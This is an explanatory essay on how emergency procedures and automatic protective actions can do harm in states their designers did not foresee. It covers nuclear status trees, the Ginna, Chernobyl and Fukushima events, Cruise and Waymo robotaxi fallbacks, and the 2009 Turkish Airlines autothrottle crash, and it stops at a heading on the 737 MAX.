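After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made utilities rewrite their emergency procedures. The NRC's *Task I.C* records the main steps. In November 1980, the agency required new analyses of small leaks, inadequate core cooling and other accidents, with procedures revised to match (NUREG-0737). It published guidelines for writing emergency procedures in September 1982 and further requirements that December. By then, all four American reactor manufacturers had submitted new technical guidelines for their plants.

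The new procedures were largely symptom-based, meaning that operators respond to measured conditions in the plant and can begin before they know the cause. For example, a crew can see that the core is too hot and needs water without knowing whether a valve has stuck or a pipe has cracked.

*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985), written for an Alabama plant with Westinghouse reactors, describes three physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel with its metal cladding, the reactor loop, and the containment building around them. Six "critical safety functions" keep those barriers intact when the reactor is supposed to be shut down. Operators check the functions in a fixed order.

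| Priority | Function | Main readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality (keeping the chain reaction stopped) | Neutron detectors outside the core |
| 2 | Core cooling | Temperature where water leaves the core; loop pressure |
| 3 | Heat sink (somewhere for the heat to go) | Steam generator levels and pressures; feedwater flow |
| 4 | Integrity of the reactor loop | Loop temperature and pressure |
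| 5 | Containment | Pressure, radiation and water level inside the building |
| 6 | Inventory (amount of reactor water) | Pressurizer level; temperature in the top of the reactor vessel |

The order mostly follows the barriers from the inside out. Subcriticality comes first because engineers sized the emergency cooling to remove only the heat left over after shutdown, so a reactor still producing power could overwhelm it. Core cooling and the heat sink come next because even the leftover heat can quickly ruin the fuel. The fourth function guards mainly against cooling the steel reactor vessel too fast while it is under pressure, which might crack it because years of radiation make the steel brittle.

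The amount of water comes last because the second check will already show if there is too little to cool the core. The sixth check is for cases in which the core has enough water but the amount is outside normal limits. The pressurizer level, which misled the crew at Three Mile Island, appears only in this last check.

### Working through a status tree

For each function, the operators have a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about readings. Every path through the tree ends in a colour. Red means the function is in jeopardy and the operators must act immediately. Orange means a severe challenge that needs prompt action, yellow means the function is not fully satisfied, and green means it is. Each ending except green has a procedure for restoring the function.

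Suppose a reactor at Farley has shut down after an unknown fault. The pressure in the loop has fallen to 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi), at which water boils at about 545°F. The temperature sensors (thermocouples) above the core read 540°F, and the pressurizer gauge shows that the tank is full.

The operators go through the subcriticality tree first. Power is below 5% and the neutron readings are falling normally, so the result is green, and they move on to core cooling. That tree has three questions:

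1. Are the thermocouples below 1,200°F? They are. If at least five had read higher, most of the liquid water would already have left the loop, and the result would be red.
2. Is the water leaving the core more than 23°F below its boiling point? This margin is called subcooling. Here it is 545 minus 540, or only 5°F, so the answer is no.
3. Are the thermocouples below 700°F? They are, so the result is yellow, and the tree names a procedure for a core whose water is at or near boiling.

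If the leak continued and the top of the core came out of the water, steam would pick up extra heat as it passed the exposed fuel. The result would turn orange once five thermocouples read above 700°F, and red above 1,200°F. The full pressurizer would not affect any of these answers.

When several functions are in trouble, the operators deal with the reds first, then the oranges, then the yellows, so a red for containment outranks an orange for core cooling. Within each colour, they follow the order of the table. If they find a red, they stop what they are doing and respond. If they find an orange, they check the remaining trees for anything worse before responding. If they find a yellow, they may carry on with the procedure they were using.

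Diagnosis is still part of this system. Farley's operators first confirm that the automatic safety equipment has worked and try to identify the accident. If they can, they follow a recovery procedure written for it, which is usually the most efficient way to bring the plant to a safe state. Meanwhile, someone keeps checking the trees, which are a last line of defence against wrong diagnoses and combinations of failures that the recovery procedures do not cover.

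The extreme remedies carry risks, which is one reason the red threshold is so high. To cool an overheated core, operators may have to restart the main pumps in a loop full of steam, outside the conditions the pumps were designed for. They may also have to lower the pressure in the steam generators quickly, which can chill the reactor vessel enough to threaten the fourth function.

### When to stop injecting water

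The second question in the core cooling tree is whether the water leaving the core has the required subcooling. If it does not, the crew keeps the injection on. By this test, the operators at Three Mile Island should have kept the injection on, because the water in their loop was boiling within minutes.

Besides subcooling, Westinghouse's guidelines called for a working heat sink, stable or rising loop pressure, and a pressurizer level back on the scale before operators stopped injection. An operator can no longer stop injection because of the level alone.

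This makes stopping too early much less likely. It does less to prevent stopping too late, and in some accidents that is harmful too.

### Ginna, 1982

On 25 January 1982, a tube burst in one of the two steam generators at the R. E. Ginna plant in New York State. Reactor water poured through the hole because it was at a much higher pressure than the water on the other side of the tube. Alarms sounded at 9:25 am. According to an NRC timeline, the reactor shut down at 9:28 and emergency injection started automatically. A minute later the pressurizer level had dropped below the bottom of the scale, and at 9:33 the operators turned off both main coolant pumps.

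Injection supplies the core with water, but it also holds up the pressure in the reactor loop, which is a drawback when a steam generator tube bursts though not when a pipe breaks. Reactor water flows through the burst tube as long as the pressure in the loop is higher than the pressure in the steam generator, so the operators have to equalize the two pressures and then stop injecting. *Clarification of a Step in Our Preliminary Evaluation of Operator Action* (Mattson, 1982), which compared the crew's actions with Westinghouse's guidelines, noted that the guidelines told operators to lower the reactor pressure as soon as the first stage of cooling was over.

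To lower the pressure, the crew opened a relief valve on the pressurizer. It worked three times. On the fourth, it began to close but then reopened because of a fault in the air system that controlled it. This time the operators recognised the problem and closed the backup valve, which took about 40 seconds to shut.

By then a steam bubble had formed in the top of the reactor vessel, and the operators could not tell how big it was. An NRC review found that they delayed stopping the injection because they feared this would make the bubble grow. The steam generator kept filling until it overflowed into the steam line, and a safety valve opened. The release of radioactive material was minor, and the NRC estimated that doses were far below its limits.

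So caution about stopping injection created a new problem. The operators had good reason for it after the accident at Three Mile Island three years earlier, but it suited a leak of unknown size better than a burst tube. Another lesson from that accident may also have made things worse. The NRC had afterwards told utilities to turn off the main coolant pumps when low pressure triggered injection, because running pumps could drain the loop faster in some small leaks. In *Generic Concerns Associated with the Ginna Steam Generator Tube Rupture Event* (1982), Michelson, who by then ran the NRC office that analysed operating experience, pointed out that turning off the pumps during a tube rupture encourages steam to form and slows the drop in pressure, which can prolong the leak. The precaution therefore helped to form the kind of steam bubble that the crew then feared.

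Caution was one cause, but Michelson added that the operators misread the tube rupture procedure and shut off a relief valve on the steam side. Using that valve would have made the safety valves less likely to be needed. If it had leaked, the crew could have closed another valve behind it, which is not possible with a safety valve. In his view the crew also lacked a reliable indicator of how much water the reactor held, and he recommended installing one promptly. But he thought some of the lessons of Three Mile Island had helped at Ginna.

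Ginna did not fully test symptom-based procedures because the plant did not yet have them. The NRC task force's report on the event, NUREG-0909, was limited to facts and findings, and other NRC offices were responsible for drawing the lessons. Michelson concluded that symptom-based procedures were essential for accidents with several failures at once. Westinghouse's proposed guidelines were still organised around particular events, and he doubted that they would be adequate for a burst tube, a steam bubble and a stuck valve together.

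The later status trees would probably have helped with the bubble. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, a steam void in the vessel produces at most a yellow result as long as the core is properly cooled, so the void alone is not a reason to keep injecting. But one of the remedies listed for it in PSEG Nuclear's *Critical Safety Function Status Trees* is to raise the pressure again, which in a tube rupture would push more water through the hole. Operators do not have to act on a yellow result, so they can put this off, but they still have to know that a tube has burst.

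### What symptom-based procedures assume

Crews depend more on their instruments when they have less need for a diagnosis, and the instruments at Ginna varied in quality. Tim Martin, who led the NRC's task force, described them to the agency's commissioners in *Discussion of Report of Task Force on Evaluation of Ginna Event* (1982). The only pressure gauge built to safety standards could not read below about 1,700 psi, and the pressure was lower than that for most of the event. The operators therefore used a gauge that did not meet those standards to judge whether the reactor water was boiling and how fast it was leaking. The control room had no display of the temperature in the pipes leaving the reactor. The temperature sensors in the pipes returning to the reactor were very close to where cold injection water entered. The thermocouples above the core were extremely valuable to the crew,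 but a calibration error made them read lower than the temperature of the water going in, which is physically implausible.

The status trees allow for some faults of this kind. Farley's core cooling tree needs five thermocouples to read above a threshold, so a few that fail high will not send the crew into drastic action. The rule does not protect against thermocouples that read too low. At Salem, a computer display works out the colours, and operators must check it against the main control room instruments before acting on it, except for the thermocouple readings. If the display shows a red, they go through that tree again by hand.

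Heat, steam and radiation inside the containment building can also distort the readings, so crews have a second set of numbers for those conditions. Salem's normal tables include a margin for instrument error. At 1,000 psi, where water boils at about 545°F, the operators treat a thermocouple reading of 523°F as the boiling point, and in bad containment conditions they use 491°F. Farley's allowance in 1985 was much bigger. Its first reactor had to show 189°F of subcooling instead of 23°F, and its second 223°F, though the owners planned changes that would bring both down to about 78°F. These margins make it unlikely that a crew will stop injection too soon because of a faulty reading, but they also keep injection running longer when the readings are right, which prolongs the leak if a tube has burst.

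No margin helps if people lose the readings or refuse to believe them. Many readings disappeared at Fukushima in 2011 when the plant lost electrical power. At Three Mile Island, the computer was programmed to print question marks for any reading over 700°F from the thermocouples above the core. When technicians measured some of the sensors directly on the morning of the accident, they got readings above 2,000°F, which managers dismissed as unreliable.

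The logic of the trees also rests on assumptions. The six functions apply only to a reactor that is meant to be shut down. All six can be green while one of the barriers is broken, as after a large pipe break in which the injection is keeping up. The thresholds also have to be right. A revision note in PSEG Nuclear's procedure records that staff preparing one edition accidentally put back four old values for the water level in the reactor vessel, including 100% where the correct figure was 93%. The old values were all higher, so a crew following that edition would have tended to see a shortage of water too early and would have had no reason to doubt the procedure.

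It is uncertain how much safer the new procedures made nuclear plants. The NRC had estimates, but they were made to set priorities. For a programme to improve procedures of all kinds, a contractor assumed that operations staff would make 30% fewer errors. It then calculated that the frequency of core melts in one common type of reactor would fall from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of operation. No one had measured the 30% reduction. Simulator tests were needed to show how crews behave when even a symptom-based procedure does not fit the situation.

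## Protective actions that do harm in an unforeseen state

Many emergency procedures lead to a protective action meant to bring a system to a safe state, such as shutting down a reactor or having an automated car pull over. Designers call such an action safe because it works from the states they considered. In other states, the same action may do nothing or make matters worse.

There may be good reason to think a harmful action is the cautious choice, as there was at Three Mile Island when the operators cut back the water to keep the pressurizer from filling up. Two later cases in nuclear plants and two in driverless taxis follow this pattern.

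| Case | State assumed | Actual state | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Enough control rods partly inserted | Nearly all rods withdrawn | Emergency shutdown | Surge of power |
| Fukushima Unit 1, 2011 | Burst cooling pipe | Pipe intact, electricity lost | Valves closed | Reactor lost its cooling |
| Cruise, 2023 | Side collision | Pedestrian under the car | Pulling over | Car dragged her 20 feet |
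| Waymo, 2025 | Few cars needing help at once | Traffic lights dark across much of a city | Waiting for a person to confirm | Cars blocked streets |

### Chernobyl: a shutdown that added power

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, an operator at unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button. A power surge destroyed the reactor within seconds.

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency published an account of the accident that year, based on what Soviet officials had told them. They revised it in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. INSAG-7 includes a report on the accident by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl.

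The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows up through about 1,700 channels in a stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, while the water absorbs some of them. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in some conditions, including those on the night of the accident, more steam meant more power, which made more steam.

Operators reduced the power by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When an operator raised a rod, the graphite took the absorbing part's place and kept water out, so that moving the rod had a bigger effect on the power. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

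When a fully raised rod started to come down, its graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the chain reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod reached it. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and they call this effect a positive scram. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

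Rods that were already partly inserted did not have this problem and began to reduce the power as soon as they moved. The button's effect therefore depended on the total length of rod already in the core. Operators expressed this as the operating reactivity margin, an equivalent number of rods. According to calculations that Steinberg's commission cites, the button strongly slowed the chain reaction if the margin was about 30 rods. At 15 rods, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds. At 7 rods, it sped up the chain reaction for the first eight seconds.

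The operators were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it spun down. They had planned to do this with the reactor producing 700 megawatts (MW) of heat, but at 12:28 am the power unexpectedly fell to 30 MW or less, and they could raise it only to 200 MW. They withdrew more control rods to compensate for a buildup in the core of xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons. A later calculation from recorded data put the margin at 8 rods just before the test.

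The test began at 1:23:04 am, and for about half a minute the readings showed no need to intervene. The operator pressed the button at 1:23:40. The commission could not establish why, but Steinberg later told Nuclear Engineering International that the shift supervisor had ordered a shutdown because the test was complete. That would have been routine, since the plant's procedures listed the button as one way to finish a planned shutdown.

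In the commission's reconstruction, the power rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds, with nearly all of the increase near the bottom of the core. Some of the fuel broke apart and burst the channels around it. Steam pressure then partly lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, which jammed the rods about halfway down. The spreading steam increased the power further.

INSAG-7 is a little more cautious, calling the effect of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". The institute that had designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, and suggested that something else, such as a pump problem, had contributed. The institute had an obvious interest in that answer, but calculations cannot easily settle the matter. In a competing study, changing the assumed starting conditions by 20% raised the peak from 31 to 64 times the initial power.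 The best evidence for the rods' role comes from a 1986 review by the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager. It compared 13 possible explanations with the plant's recorded data, and only the one involving the rods was consistent with the data.

Engineers had measured the positive scram in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and unit 4 at Chernobyl. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants that he intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods. Nobody imposed the limit, apparently because many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Even that limit might not have been enough, since the commission estimated that it would still have allowed a margin as low as 3 to 5 rods.

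### Which charges against the operators remain

In 1986 the Soviet delegation blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on operators who had broken the rules, and did not mention the flaw in the control rods. INSAG-7 later withdrew or weakened several of the charges against the operators.

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 MW, which was forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
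| They blocked the automatic shutdown for when both turbines stop | Procedures required this at low power |
| They disabled the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this, and had; it did not affect the accident |
| They disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | They left it at a lower setting, a technical violation, but it still worked |
| They ran all eight main pumps | No rule forbade it, but the flow through some pumps exceeded a limit |
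| They ran with too small a margin of rods | Confirmed, and more dangerous than anyone had said in 1986 |

Steinberg's commission still counted completely disconnecting the emergency cooling as a violation, although it agreed that this made no difference. INSAG-7 also criticises the operators for running the reactor with water entering the core very close to boiling. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that the regulations allowed this and that operators could not avoid it.

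Two serious charges against the operators remain. They ran the reactor below the minimum margin of 15 rods, both during the test and for several hours the previous day. They also changed the test when they could not reach 700 MW, without stopping to have someone review the new plan. INSAG-7 calls their critical actions "most ill judged".

However, the operators could not easily see the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and no alarm sounded when it was too low. According to INSAG-7, they probably did not know its value during the test. They understood the minimum as a way to keep the power evenly spread through a very large core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

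The rule about the margin was also flawed. It required operators to shut the reactor down immediately if the margin fell to 15 rods, but a low margin was what made a shutdown dangerous. The commission thought that from about 12:30 am, an emergency shutdown would probably have damaged the core. If an operator had noticed the violation at 1:20 and obeyed the rule, the result might well have been the same.

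Chernobyl is therefore only partly an example of an accident that happened while procedures were followed correctly. The operators broke the rule about the margin, but they could reasonably expect the shutdown button to work. According to the commission, a reactor could also have reached a similar state without any violation. If an automatic system had cut its power from full to 200 or 300 MW, the margin could have fallen below 15 rods about an hour later, and shutting the reactor down could then have caused a similar accident.

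The later fixes relied less on the operators. Engineers replaced the rods with ones that left no water at the bottom of the channels, cut the insertion time to 12 seconds, and added 24 fast rods designed to act in under 2.5 seconds. The minimum margin rose to 30 rods, and new instructions set a minimum power of 700 MW for steady operation.

### Fukushima: valves that closed when the power failed

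At Chernobyl, a person started the harmful action. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a safety circuit did it, and for hours nobody knew.

When a huge earthquake struck at 2:46 pm on 11 March 2011, the plant's three running reactors shut down automatically. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which can cool a reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in a tank of water, condenses, and runs back to the reactor by gravity. Both condensers started automatically at 2:52.

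The condensers worked so well that the reactor began to cool too fast. Plant rules limited the temperature change to 55°C per hour to protect the steel from stress. According to an IAEA timeline, the operators shut off both condensers at 3:03 to stay within that limit, by closing a valve on each return pipe. From 3:17 they used only condenser A, opening and closing its return valve three times to hold the pressure steady. The Japanese government's investigation, in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, found that this was the standard procedure.

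Then the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment. Unit 1 lost its AC supply at about 3:37, and it lost its battery power too. The pressure had just started to rise, so the return valve was probably closed when the power failed. The operators could not remember whether they had left it open or closed, and the lamps that showed its position were out.

They also did not know that the loss of power had made the condensers' other valves start to close. The pipes of an isolation condenser carry reactor steam outside the containment, so a burst pipe could release radioactive material. To prevent this, a circuit compares the pressures at a bend in the pipe. If the difference suggests a break, the current in the circuit stops, which makes motors close the valves. Designers often build safety circuits this way so that a cut wire triggers the protection instead of disabling it. The drawback is that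 a power failure also stops the current, so the valves start to close even when no pipe has burst.

Closing the valves is the right response to a burst pipe, and it may also be harmless after an electrical fault if the reactor has other cooling. But at unit 1, investigators found no sign that the pipes had burst, and the main alternative for injecting water at high pressure needed battery power that the operators no longer had.

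The valve motors also needed electricity, and a valve took 20 to 30 seconds to close. At least one valve closed completely, but the valves inside the containment seem to have stopped partway when their own power supply failed. Without AC power, the operators could have reopened those valves only by hand, from inside the containment.

Nobody on the shift had ever operated the condensers. The operators read the event-based and symptom-based emergency procedures by flashlight, but these did not cover the loss of all AC and battery power and were written for working instruments and controls. At about 5:15 pm, engineers in the plant's emergency centre estimated from a few brief readings that the water would fall to the top of the fuel within an hour. A working condenser should have prevented this, but in the confusion nobody inferred from the estimate that the condensers were not working.

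At 6:18 some of the lamps came back on and showed that two valves on condenser A were closed. One of them should have been open, so the operators correctly guessed that the safety circuit had shut it. They opened both valves and saw a little steam outside, then none. They feared that the tank was running out of water and the pipes might burst, so they closed the return valve at 6:25. They reopened it at about 9:30, after finding in the procedures that the tank should last for several hours. The tank was still 65% full that October, compared with a normal level of about 80%.

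Investigators mostly think these decisions made little difference. The government investigation concluded that the reactor had probably lost almost all its cooling soon after the tsunami, and that starting and stopping the condenser after that would have had an extremely small effect. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimated that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on. TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that the water had reached the top of the fuel by 5:46 pm, half an hour before the lamps came back. A later TEPCO study gave the 6:25 decision more weight, because the tank had enough water for the condenser to keep cooling.

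The cooldown limit probably mattered even less. If the operators had left the return valve open, the safety circuit would have tried to close it. The circuit also shut another valve in the same loop, which would have blocked the flow anyway. The operators followed the procedure correctly until the tsunami, but the flood caused most of the harm, so this case is also only a partial example.

### Cruise: pulling over with a person underneath

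Automated vehicles have fallbacks too, usually stopping at once or pulling over. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Smart Cities Dive, the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped, but then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. Fortune (2024) reported that it dragged her 20 feet at less than 8 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

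Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes. According to a summary in the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. Afterwards, according to Carrier Management (2024), it failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and got the taxi's own position wrong. Because it classified the crash as a side impact, it moved the taxi towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

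Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The software pulled the car over as its designers intended, but they had not required a separate check that nobody was under the car.

Exponent's analysis was an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to review its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who writes about automated driving, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report discusses Cruise's internal conversations at length but none of GM's. This is a good reason to be cautious about the report's account of who knew what, but there is less reason to doubt the technical findings, which were unfavorable to Cruise.

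California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. By Cruise's account, one reason the state gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that would have kept a car stationary in the same situation.

### Waymo: waiting for confirmation in a power cut

Staying put can also cause trouble, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major intersections, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

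Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may first request confirmation that this is safe. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a team of human "fleet response" agents who handle requests from the cars.

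The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the four-way-stop rule often worked. But the requests came in faster than the agents could answer them, and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

Delays can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose ten agents can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. When 15 requests arrive each minute, cars wait only seconds. If that number doubles to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are in the queue, and a car that joins it will wait 15 minutes.

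Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked in smaller outages. The company had then grown without changing the procedure. The airlines that replaced their 737s a few at a time had also kept a procedure while the conditions around it changed.

The human agents backed up the software's judgement, but a single power cut made many cars need them at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This probably made it harder for the agents to help. Some stopped taxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that agents may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system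 handles each car separately.

Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the outage and the dark signals. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic at some intersections. But the company's account does not give the number of requests or how long cars waited, so outsiders cannot judge how much the taxis added to it. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

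In January 2026 Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo was rolling out an update to give every car information about regional power cuts, which should let the cars cross dark intersections with less hesitation. This should reduce requests, but it relies on the outage information being correct and on the cars recognising exceptions, such as an intersection where a police officer is directing traffic.

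### Choosing a fallback when the state is uncertain

It seems that no single fallback would have been right for both taxi cases. Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, while Waymo's cars needed to keep moving or at least get out of the way.

One way to choose is to compare the harm each action would do if the software is wrong about the situation. Suppose that after a crash, someone is under the car with probability *p*. If the car moves, the expected harm is *p* × *H*, where *H* is the harm of dragging a person. If it stays, it blocks the lane, a smaller harm, *B*. The car should stay if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay whenever *p* is above 1 in 10,000.

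A program that acts on the explanation that seems most likely can make a serious mistake. After a collision, a self-driving car programmed this way would pull over even if there were a 10% chance that someone was underneath it, because a side impact would still be more likely.

The calculation's weakness is that it treats *B* as fixed. Other drivers can usually get around one stopped taxi. If hundreds stop in the same part of a city, they can block one another and everyone else, and in an earthquake or a fire they could do serious harm. The harm from stopping one car therefore depends on how many others have stopped, which its software may have no way to detect.

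Designers also need to ask how likely an assumption is to hold when the protective action starts, which may be very different from how often it holds on an ordinary day. There is rarely a person under a car, but the chance is much higher just after a collision. Waymo's agents usually had time to answer, but traffic lights tend to go dark in large numbers, so many requests arrive together. At Fukushima, the safety circuit closed the condenser's valves when the power failed, just when the reactor most needed cooling that could run without pumps. The rule at Chernobyl that called for a shutdown when the rod margin was low had the same fault.

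When the state is unclear, it also helps to choose an action that someone can undo. A car that stops after a crash can still pull over a minute later, once a person has looked at the camera images. This is a strong argument for stopping first, but only if someone is available to look. In San Francisco, many of the cars were waiting for the same group of people. At Fukushima, the operators realized within three hours that the valves might have closed, but by then they had no power to reopen the ones inside the containment.

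## Automation that acts on information the crew cannot see

At Fukushima, the operators did not know that a safety circuit had started closing their valves. Airline crews have similar trouble with automatic flight systems, and researchers call the result an automation surprise. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) define this as a situation in which the system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did. The definition comes from a 1997 chapter that Woods and Sarter wrote with Charles Billings.

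Such surprises can make a procedure fail because many procedures assume the automation is doing what the crew expects. On a normal approach, for instance, pilots let an automatic throttle control the speed while they read the landing checklist. If the throttle has stopped holding the speed, they can complete every item correctly while the aircraft slows towards a stall.

### How a surprise builds up

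Most automation surprises involve modes, which are settings that change how a system responds to the same input. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a remote control that works both a television and a video recorder. Someone watching a film presses "mute" when the phone rings, and nothing happens because the remote is still in video mode. The remote has no display, so the only way to know its mode is to remember which button was pressed last.

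An aircraft has many modes, and its systems can switch between them without a new command from the pilots. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when a system acts on its own, the crew's understanding of it has gaps, and its displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discover the problem when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. They normally have time to sort it out at high altitude but may not close to the ground.

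### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

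The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a signal off the ground. During the approach, the left one read −8 feet. Investigators never found a single root cause. The altimeter marked the reading as valid, so the systems that used it did not switch to the one on the right.

The first officer, flying from the right-hand seat, had 4,000 hours in the air force but was new to the airline and still under supervision. The captain was also his instructor, and a third pilot was observing. They were using the right-hand autopilot, which got the correct height from the right altimeter. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height from the left one.

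Air traffic control kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet and turned it towards the runway late, so it met the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway, from above. The crew had to descend and slow down at the same time. They expected the engines to go to idle, which they did. But the autothrottle had entered "retard flare", a mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown, normally below 27 feet. The flaps were out far enough to permit it, and the false height reading met the other main condition. The autothrottle was responding as designed to a situation that did not exist, as was the Cruise taxi that pulled over after its software classified the crash as a side impact.

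The pilots' displays showed the word "RETARD". Sidney Dekker, whom the board commissioned to study the crew's performance, explains in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) that this word could mean either of two modes. The first is for ordinary descents, after which the autothrottle goes back to protecting the selected speed. In the second, retard flare, the autothrottle doesn't hold any speed, and it pulls the throttles back to idle if a pilot pushes them forward and lets go.

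For about 70 seconds both modes would have looked the same from the cockpit. At 750 feet, the speed fell below the 144 knots the crew had selected. The engines should have powered up but stayed at idle. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path, which slowed the aircraft further. Meanwhile, the pilots were working through the landing checklist. The stall warning came 24 seconds later, at 460 feet.

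The first officer pushed the throttles forward at once. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. Nine seconds after the warning, the throttles were fully forward, but the wing had already stalled. The aircraft was about 350 feet up, too low to recover.

### What the pilots knew and what they missed

The pilots knew the left altimeter was faulty and had discussed it during the descent. Dekker thinks they may have believed that using the right-hand autopilot and its computer protected them from the fault. Boeing's manuals and training suggested as much, and left out the fact that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter, whichever autopilot was flying. The Dutch Safety Board agreed that the crew could not have known this, and found that their manuals had no procedure for a radio altimeter fault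 in flight.

The board was more critical of how the crew watched the speed. It concluded that the aircraft stalled because they had failed to monitor the airspeed and the angle of the nose. At 126 knots the frame around the speed reading had changed colour and begun to flash. The board also cited a company rule that, in poor visibility, a crew whose preparations are incomplete at 1,000 feet must go around. This crew had still not finished the landing checklist at 500 feet.

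Dekker argues that the problem was unusually hard for the pilots to notice. The aircraft kept slowing down when it should have held its speed, and the display kept showing the same word, so there was no sudden change to alert them. He found no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed or that the pilots worked together badly. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, and the airline's training at least matched the industry standard, so Dekker doubted that other airlines were any better protected.

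Dekker's account explains well why the crew did not suspect the autothrottle, but it is a weaker answer to the point about going around, because that rule works even if nobody suspects anything. At 1,000 feet the aircraft was still flying faster than its selected speed, and a crew that broke off the approach there would probably have been safe. The accident is therefore only a partial example of one that happens while people follow procedures correctly. The controllers had also departed from their rules. When they wanted an aircraft to turn late, they were supposed to offer the crew the turn and clear them to a lower altitude. More than half of the approaches to that runway involved late turns, and controllers normally gave them without an offer.

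Boeing had known about the fault. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which the autothrottle had entered retard flare at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, the company concluded that pilots would have enough warning to step in. That year it also told airlines not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of order before departure, but it did not extend the advice to failures in the air. Boeing later explained that an emergency checklist must begin with a failure the crew can readily identify from an alert, and this failure produced no alert. The rule is reasonable, but it means no checklist can cover a fault the aircraft does not detect.

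From 2006, new 737s came with software that blocked the mode if the two altimeters' readings differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use the software because their autothrottles came from another manufacturer. Boeing made a compatible version after the crash and the FAA required airlines to install it, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted in January 2020.

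The same investigation found that the Dutch board had toned down its criticism of Boeing after comments from an American team that included the company, and that it had never published Dekker's study. The board released the study a day after the investigation was published, the newspaper reported in *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*. Pieter van Vollenhoven, who had chaired the board, denied that pressure had influenced its findings, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch investigators ‘played down’ design flaws after 2009 Boeing crash* (2020).

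### The 737 MAX and its hidden software

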